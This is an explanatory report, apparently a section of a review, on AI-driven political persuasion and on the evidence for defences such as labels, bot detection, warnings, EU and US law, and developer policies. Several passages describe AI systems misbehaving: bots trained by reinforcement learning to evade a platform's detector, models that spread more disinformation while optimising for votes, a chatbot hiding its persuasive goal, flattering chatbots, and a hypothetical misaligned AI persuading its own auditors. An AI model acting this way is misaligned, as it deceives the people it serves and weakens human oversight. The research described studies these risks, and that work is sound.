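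The swarm's parts exist, and researchers have put them together in simulations. *IO Factory* (2026), for example, models the whole life cycle of an AI-run campaign in a controlled simulation. The claim that such a campaign could change a real population's opinions remains conjecture.

### Personal agents as a channel of influence

A personal agent doesn't have to compete for attention as a swarm does, because the user already gives it attention when assigning a task. An agent that browses for someone decides which sources to open, what to quote and what to leave out. In one experiment, chatbot advisors with hidden goals shifted people's choices, but there is no comparable test of an agent that manages someone's news for months.

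*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) raises a more specific worry about agents with memory. Two residents could ask the same question about the toll road, and one might get the transport ministry's study while the other gets a report from a commuters' group. Neither would know that the other's answer was different. The difference might come from helpful personalization or a hidden instruction, and nobody could tell which from a single answer. Whether memory changes the sources agents cite is an open question. The potential audience for election questions is also still limited, at 11 percent of registered voters in a September 2026 survey the paper cites.

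Agents can also help people write. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) describes "mirroring and steering", in which a model trained on someone's writing suggests words that feel like their own. It leaves open whether this affects only what people write or also what they think.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges of this kind, such as selective facts, can add up to a significant influence. In the best available test, however, Velez and colleagues found no build-up over eight weeks. But their chatbot only talked to people. An agent that reads a user's messages could control whether a campaign's text reaches the user, and so affect what they do without changing their mind about anything.

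### Agents that run their own experiments

The clearest case of a working feedback loop comes from advertising. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used clicks to train a model for it. Meta compared past advertisements that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click rate as better. It trained a reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

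In Meta's ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those using a model trained on clicks got a click rate 6.7 percent higher than those using a model trained to imitate good advertisements. An increase of that size would raise a rate of 3 percent to 3.2 percent. The difference is probably not due to chance, though the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.03). Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions. The method would work for any outcome that a company can measure often enough. Meta chose clicks because purchases were too rare to train on, and changes in political opinion are much harder to observe than purchases.

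Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, built a system of AI agents to automate experiments. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed studies, ran them online with 288 people, analysed the results and wrote the papers. The studies concerned visual memory and mental imagery. Most of the team worked for the company that owns the system. A project took 17 hours of processing on average, which cost about $114, while the participants cost about $4,500.

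AI has made only part of this process cheap, since the people accounted for about 98 percent of the cost in those figures. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues write that swarms may run millions of tiny A/B tests and spread the winning versions at machine speed. That is imaginable for tests that measure clicks. But detecting a one-point difference in opinion takes roughly 39,000 answers per message, so a thousand comparisons of two messages would take 78 million answers. A five-point difference takes only about 1,600 answers per message, and a reward model reduces the number needed by applying what it learned from one message to others. Still, the number of people willing to say what they think limits how fast opinion testing can go.

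One way around the limit is to train on simulated people. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a model talks with a simulated listener. After every turn, the software questions the listener outside the conversation and rewards the persuader for the change in belief since the last turn. This gives the controller a measurement at every step, which no operator has with real people. But the persuader is learning to persuade a language model. If simulated listeners change their minds too readily and misjudge which comments people find convincing, as in the British study, some of what it learns will fail on real people.

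### Four positions in the loop

AI makes it cheaper to write, design tests and analyse data, and all of these capabilities can be bought. It helps much less with getting real measurements and an audience. The table compares who has these.

| Position | Can sense | Can act on | Can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | What users read, post, skip and stop posting | The order and visibility of posts and replies | Its ranking rules, and which posts it hid from whom |
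| Model developer | What users tell its models | Answers, sources, suggestions and how well the model argues each side | Training methods and hidden instructions |
| Government | Public posts, official records and data it can compel | Law, state media, deletions and punishment | Orders to companies and posts by its employees, until documents leak |
| Well-funded campaign | Surveys, voter files and responses to its own messages | Advertisements, texts, hired staff and accounts | Who paid, though not always from the platform or AI company |

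A campaign is in the weakest position because it has to buy both its audience and its measurements from others, who can watch what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic found the operations described earlier because the operators were their customers. A platform owner or developer who wanted to steer opinion would have no supplier watching in the same way.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, writes that researchers still know little about the policies that govern political conversations with AI systems. According to Timoneda, a system's political behaviour varies with the user, the topic and the release. An auditor who finds a slant in one version may therefore find a different one a few months later, and have no way of knowing whether anyone intended either.

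A government can hold more than one position of influence. It can compel a platform to hand over data, and it can influence models it doesn't own by controlling material they learn from. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe research by Waight and others that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on this material made open models more favourable towards China's institutions and leaders. But when a government punishes dissent, people hide their views, which makes its measurements less reliable. A company that steers people secretly doesn't have this problem, because its users see no reason to pretend.

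### Who gets the persuasive models

In their *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training mattered more than scale. They argue that powerful actors with privileged access to such post-training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion, and so become even more powerful.

Their own results are also the main counter-evidence, because the same kind of training made a small open model at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one from 2024. A secret training method or a very large model may therefore not protect an advantage for long, but data on how real people respond might. The small model's training depended on tens of thousands of measured conversations, and Meta's advertising model, which was also small, depended on the company's records of clicks. Anyone can download an open model, but only a few organizations can collect such records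 as a by-product of their business.

In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish the power of those who use persuasive AI from the power of those who supply it. Rich campaigns could gain if they have better models than their rivals. If everyone has the same model, the advantage could pass to the developer, who decides which positions the model will argue for. Suppose both sides of the toll-road debate rent one model, which the developer has made slightly more persuasive for the road, so that it moves listeners 8 points when arguing for the road and 7 when arguing against it. Neither side could easily discover this, since the gap might just mean that the case for the road is better.

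They also give the case for a levelling effect, in which cheap, good persuasion could let a small charity compete with a rich opponent that used to hire better advocates. This is plausible where the charity already has people to talk to, such as its donors. But getting strangers into a conversation would still cost money, and the richer side can pay to reach more of them.

### What cheaper persuasion does to the incentives of those in power

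*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling elite would do with public opinion if changing it became cheap. The elite prefers one of two policies but can enact it only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to shift support, but moving twice as many people costs more than twice as much. The elite doesn't know which policy it will prefer next time.

Suppose a government wants the toll road this year, 60 percent of the public supports it, and there is an even chance that the government will want to cancel it next year. Suppose also that the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the share of people moved, and that costs in both years count equally. The government's best plan is then to lower support for its own road to about 57 percent now. This keeps a majority in favor, makes a later reversal easier, and reduces the expected total cost of persuasion by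 a third compared with waiting.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and calls this the "polarization pull". Lower persuasion costs strengthen this pull. Suppose the right policy is worth 1 to the government each year, moving a share x of the public costs 25x², and 90 percent of the public support the road. Preparing for a reversal then costs too much, so the government leaves opinion alone. If the cost falls to 5x², the government gains by reducing support to about 77 percent.

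The calculation changes if a rival with the opposite preferences will take over next year. The rival will overturn a majority only if doing so costs less than 1. If persuasion costs 25x², a 70 percent majority is safe, so the government may prefer to build a broad consensus and lock its policy in. At 5x², a safe majority has to be about 95 percent. Below 4x², the rival would overturn even unanimous support, so the government can't lock its policy in. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, low persuasion costs then lead both elites back towards an even split.

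The model is useful because it shows that an elite may not want everyone to agree with it. But it assumes that opinion stays where the elite put it, whereas most measured effects of AI persuasion fade within months. If support drifts back, there is little point in preparing public opinion for next year. "Polarization" here means only that opinion is evenly divided, not that the two sides hate each other. Nobody has estimated what moving a population costs, so we can't use the model to tell which of these situations applies to a given country.

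It also assumes that the two elites take turns. Someone who could steer opinion might use that ability to keep the other side from taking its turn. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that a swarm could help by spreading doubts about courts, election commissions and statistics offices until people accept a postponed election or the rejection of a certified result. This would take less persuasion than winning a majority for the takeover, because leaving people unsure whom to believe may be enough. This is a scenario, and it isn't based on any case in which AI made the difference.

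An AI system might itself hold the influence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a system with goals its developers didn't intend could persuade the people who audit it. This would require only a few conversations with the right employees rather than a mass audience.

### When the usual replies fail

If two rival campaigns reach the same people with equally good AI, much of their effect should cancel out, as it did in the simple opinion model with two sources. People who doubt that any of this leads to control often make this argument. But on many subjects, a campaign has no organized opponent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that the two sides may not be evenly matched, because honest campaigners can't use impersonation or deception, and feeds often reward outrage.

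If rival candidates both trained AI models to win votes, their gains would largely cancel out, but any added disinformation would remain. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to people.

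The argument that people's attention is limited is stronger, though limited attention protects the public mainly from newcomers, who still have to find an audience. It also offers less protection when a few people's views matter more than the average person's. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio remained the most widely used news source in 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that those online include many journalists, politicians and civil servants, who might mistake a fabricated consensus for national opinion and pass it on.

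There is only weak evidence so far that people will learn to distrust what AI tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that users trust and prefer chatbots that flatter them, which endorse their views almost 50 percent more than other people would. General distrust could also do harm, since people may dismiss real critics as bots or stop taking part in debate. An operator who wants opponents to give up could welcome that, and according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, some operators may even want their fake accounts to be exposed.

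Finally, users can leave. This is a real threat to a chatbot company, and participants in the eight-week experiment did become slightly less willing to keep using the biased assistant. Handoff documents make leaving easier because people can take their preferences with them. Leaving a social network is harder when friends and customers stay, and users can't object to manipulation they haven't noticed. Too many fake accounts could drive users away, but fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues therefore expect platforms to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

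All four replies depend on somebody outside seeing what is happening, so they are weakest when one actor controls both the channel and the measurement. Suppose that of every 100 posts about the toll road, 60 oppose it and 40 support it. The platform's owner quietly hides half of the opposing posts, so 57 percent of the 70 visible posts support the road. The opposing campaign may decide that it has lost. Journalists report that the town now supports the road, and residents who dislike it conclude that they are in the minority. Nobody has a reason to distrust the posts, because real neighbours wrote them all. The owner can still see all 100 and knows how much opposition is left. An independent telephone survey would also reveal that opposition, unless the apparent majority had already changed some minds.

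## Defences and rules, and how well they work

A defence can interrupt a feedback loop by limiting what the operator measures, by blocking or exposing the operator's actions, by changing the loop's goal, or by making people harder to influence. Researchers have tested labels, detection software and warnings, and much of this work was done in 2026. They have hardly tested limits on data or audits of feeds, although European law relies heavily on both.

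### Limits on data

An operator who knows less about people should find them harder to steer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data. Since October 2025, separate EU rules have required political advertisements to show who sponsored them and how the advertiser chose whom to target. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

Nobody has measured how much such limits on data reduce persuasion, but experiments on targeting suggest they don't reduce it much. In the largest study of AI persuasion, about 95 percent of the effect remained without personalization. Platforms and chatbot companies also collect most of the data they need by running their services. Data limits do more against outsiders if someone enforces them in time, but the FTC ruled against Cambridge Analytica more than a year after the firm had filed for bankruptcy.

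### Labels on AI content

Labelling a written argument as AI-generated, which is meant to make readers more cautious, doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a little-debated policy, such as paying college athletes. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support among people told that an "expert AI model" wrote the argument differed by only 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96) from support among people who saw no label. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust.

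Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know that they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive. In the week before the rule took effect, they had UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot, which for some of them carried a prominent label and a permanent banner. Support for the policies it promoted rose by 13.1 points among those who saw the label and by 12.6 among those who didn't. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. Even without it, at least 98 percent knew that they had talked to a chatbot.

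Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in what AI-generated images seemed to show by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels have more effect on pictures because a picture persuades partly as evidence that something happened, which a label undermines, while an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. The main weakness in both cases is that an operator who wants to deceive people will leave the label off.

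### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. How well this works is hard to test because nobody has a full list of the accounts in a real campaign. So in *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted AI-written campaigns on invented subjects among real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, which also posted ordinary material as cover.

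Software that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts did no better than chance once an AI reworded the posts, spread them over six hours and dropped the links. A detector that compared meaning, even between English and Russian, found every campaign whose channels posted their message four times a day. When the channels posted one vague message a day, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80 percent of the channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag 16.6 percent of the real channels too. With 10 planted channels among 195 real ones, it would wrongly flag about 32 real channels to catch 8 planted ones.

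False alarms were also more common for some groups of channels than for others. In that campaign, the detector flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A detector based on shared wording flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. The groups were small, but channels that relay the same sources evidently resemble a campaign.

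Bots can also learn to avoid detection. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. It used 80 bots trained by reinforcement learning to promote four positions, such as a wealth tax, while evading the network's bot detector. Participants reported suspected bots every day but never reported 38 of the 80. When the researchers gave more weight to reliable reporters, 67 percent of the accounts that participants flagged were bots, compared with 35 to 56 percent of those flagged by existing AI detectors. Combining human reports with software worked best, but only after the researchers retrained the software on data from the same experiment, data a platform wouldn't have when a campaign begins.

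Bot detectors would probably do worse on real platforms than in tests. One detector flagged every account and was still right 51 percent of the time, so about half the accounts in the comparison must have been bots. Where bots are rarer, the same methods would accuse many more real people. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) looks instead for signs that AI wrote an account's posts, but this clue will become less useful as ordinary users write with AI too. Identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive but would not stop an operator who recruits real people, as the Russian group behind the Latin American research centre did.

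### The loss of American monitoring

Someone also has to investigate what the software finds. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and account removals, according to DiResta. Platforms often gave outside researchers data on removed accounts, so the researchers could check who was behind an operation and whether it had drawn any attention.

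Much of this capacity has gone. Stanford wound down the observatory's election work in 2024. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed that December. In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and cut the election-disinformation work of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In August 2026, X announced a takedown of suspected Chinese accounts, its first public takedown in years, but did not describe what most of them had posted. The observatory used to analyse such posts. Reports by OpenAI and Anthropic fill part of the gap, but each company sees only its own users.

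### Audits and a choice of feeds

Rules can also address what a feed optimizes. Some researchers have proposed penalties for shifting users' preferences, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets companies choose what their feeds optimize. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling.

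Letting users choose their feed is probably a weak protection against steering. Most participants in the X experiment had left the algorithmic feed on, and turning it off did not measurably change their political views. Audits could detect steering, but one that only counted restricted accounts could miss a slant, as the shadow-banning model showed.

The European Commission has begun to enforce the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for selling a "verified" mark without properly checking who bought it, for flaws in its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objected that the feed keeps recommending more of whatever users respond to, even content about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026)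 reports that officials called this the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still respond, and risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue. The case concerns mental health, so it does not show how the Commission would handle a feed that covertly favoured a political side.

### Warnings and training

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence much more than telling them only that it is a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support shifted by 6.3 points, half as much as without any disclosure. Participants also argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Such a disclosure depends on the operator's honesty,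 so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit.

A general warning may work nearly as well as a specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people in a few sentences that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48.1 percent (interval 36.8 to 59.5), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in AI did not fall significantly.

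Participants in both studies saw the message just before a single conversation, and its effect may weaken as people get used to it. A warning also has to reach people, and if it reached only a fifth of a chatbot's users, total persuasion would fall by about a tenth. Longer training has also shown promise. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), about 15 minutes of playing the part of a model in training lowered people's odds of being persuaded by AI.

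Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct them, some participants read that its training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40). Participants who saw it also wrote and argued more, and their trust in AI fell slightly. Democrats and Republicans got opposite versions of the warning, so a politician could use such warnings to shield supporters from unwelcome facts. Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their neutral warning has the same drawback.

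### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under strict conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

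The ban can cover a system that nobody designed to manipulate, because an effect is enough. The harm requirement is the bigger obstacle to applying it. Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to promote the toll road. The concealment might count as deceptive, but the Commission's guidelines describe harm as physical, psychological or financial, which doesn't include a changed opinion about a road. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in this sense. An average shift as small as the one in the eight-week chatbot experiment would also be hard to call a material distortion.

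The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no formal enforcement of the Act's prohibitions as of April 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

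### American law

The United States has no federal counterpart to this ban. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and federal law bars foreigners from spending money on American elections. Since 2019, California has prohibited undisclosed bots that mislead people into thinking they are human in order to sell something or influence a vote.

The First Amendment limits how much further lawmakers can go. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An owner who deliberately favoured one side might therefore have stronger protection than a company whose software maximizes clicks.

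### What AI developers forbid and test

The main AI developers differ in how they treat manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company watches for. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company has tested for manipulation in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

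OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk, and the company compared its models' arguments with those of Reddit users. The April 2025 version dropped the category and left persuasion to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's usage policy once banned campaign content broadly, but since September 2025 it has focused on deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. OpenAI's policy bans political campaigning altogether. Both companies have published tests of whether their models treat political sides evenly.

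These rules mostly restrict customers, and they don't reliably stop a model from following instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 argued for policies after being told to hide that goal. Customers can also switch to open models. Capping the length and speed of replies removed AI's lead over expert debaters, so a cap would weaken persuasion, but it would also make chatbots less useful. A developer that steers its own users may be restrained mainly by practical limits. Velez and colleagues argue that only overt persuasion would have a meaningful effect, and that it is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers than covert persuasion.

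### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Whoever can punish manipulation has to define it, and can use that power against opponents. Because manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, almost any campaign could be accused of it. The Chinese censors who removed a false rumour about iodized salt also removed posts about protests.

American officials make a similar charge about their own government's past work. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a research group that DiResta helped run. DiResta replies that the center sent the group 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The group passed nine to platforms, which made their own decisions, and none of the tips included a request to remove anything. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, but the full documents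 are public. A critic could still object that a government tip carries some pressure even without a request. The Supreme Court did not settle when such contact becomes coercion, because it ruled in the main case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

One reply is to police conduct, such as fake identities and hidden sponsors, so that nobody has to judge whether a message is true. This narrows the power but doesn't make it neutral, as the uneven false alarms on Telegram show. Another is to expose operations and leave the posts up, although the experiment with partisan warnings shows that exposure can also be misused. Defenders of regulation also argue that doing nothing leaves the same power with unelected platform owners. That argument best supports rules that let outsiders see what platforms and governments do, such as those requiring access to data and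 disclosure of instructions. It supports bans much less when they require an official to decide whose judgement has been impaired.
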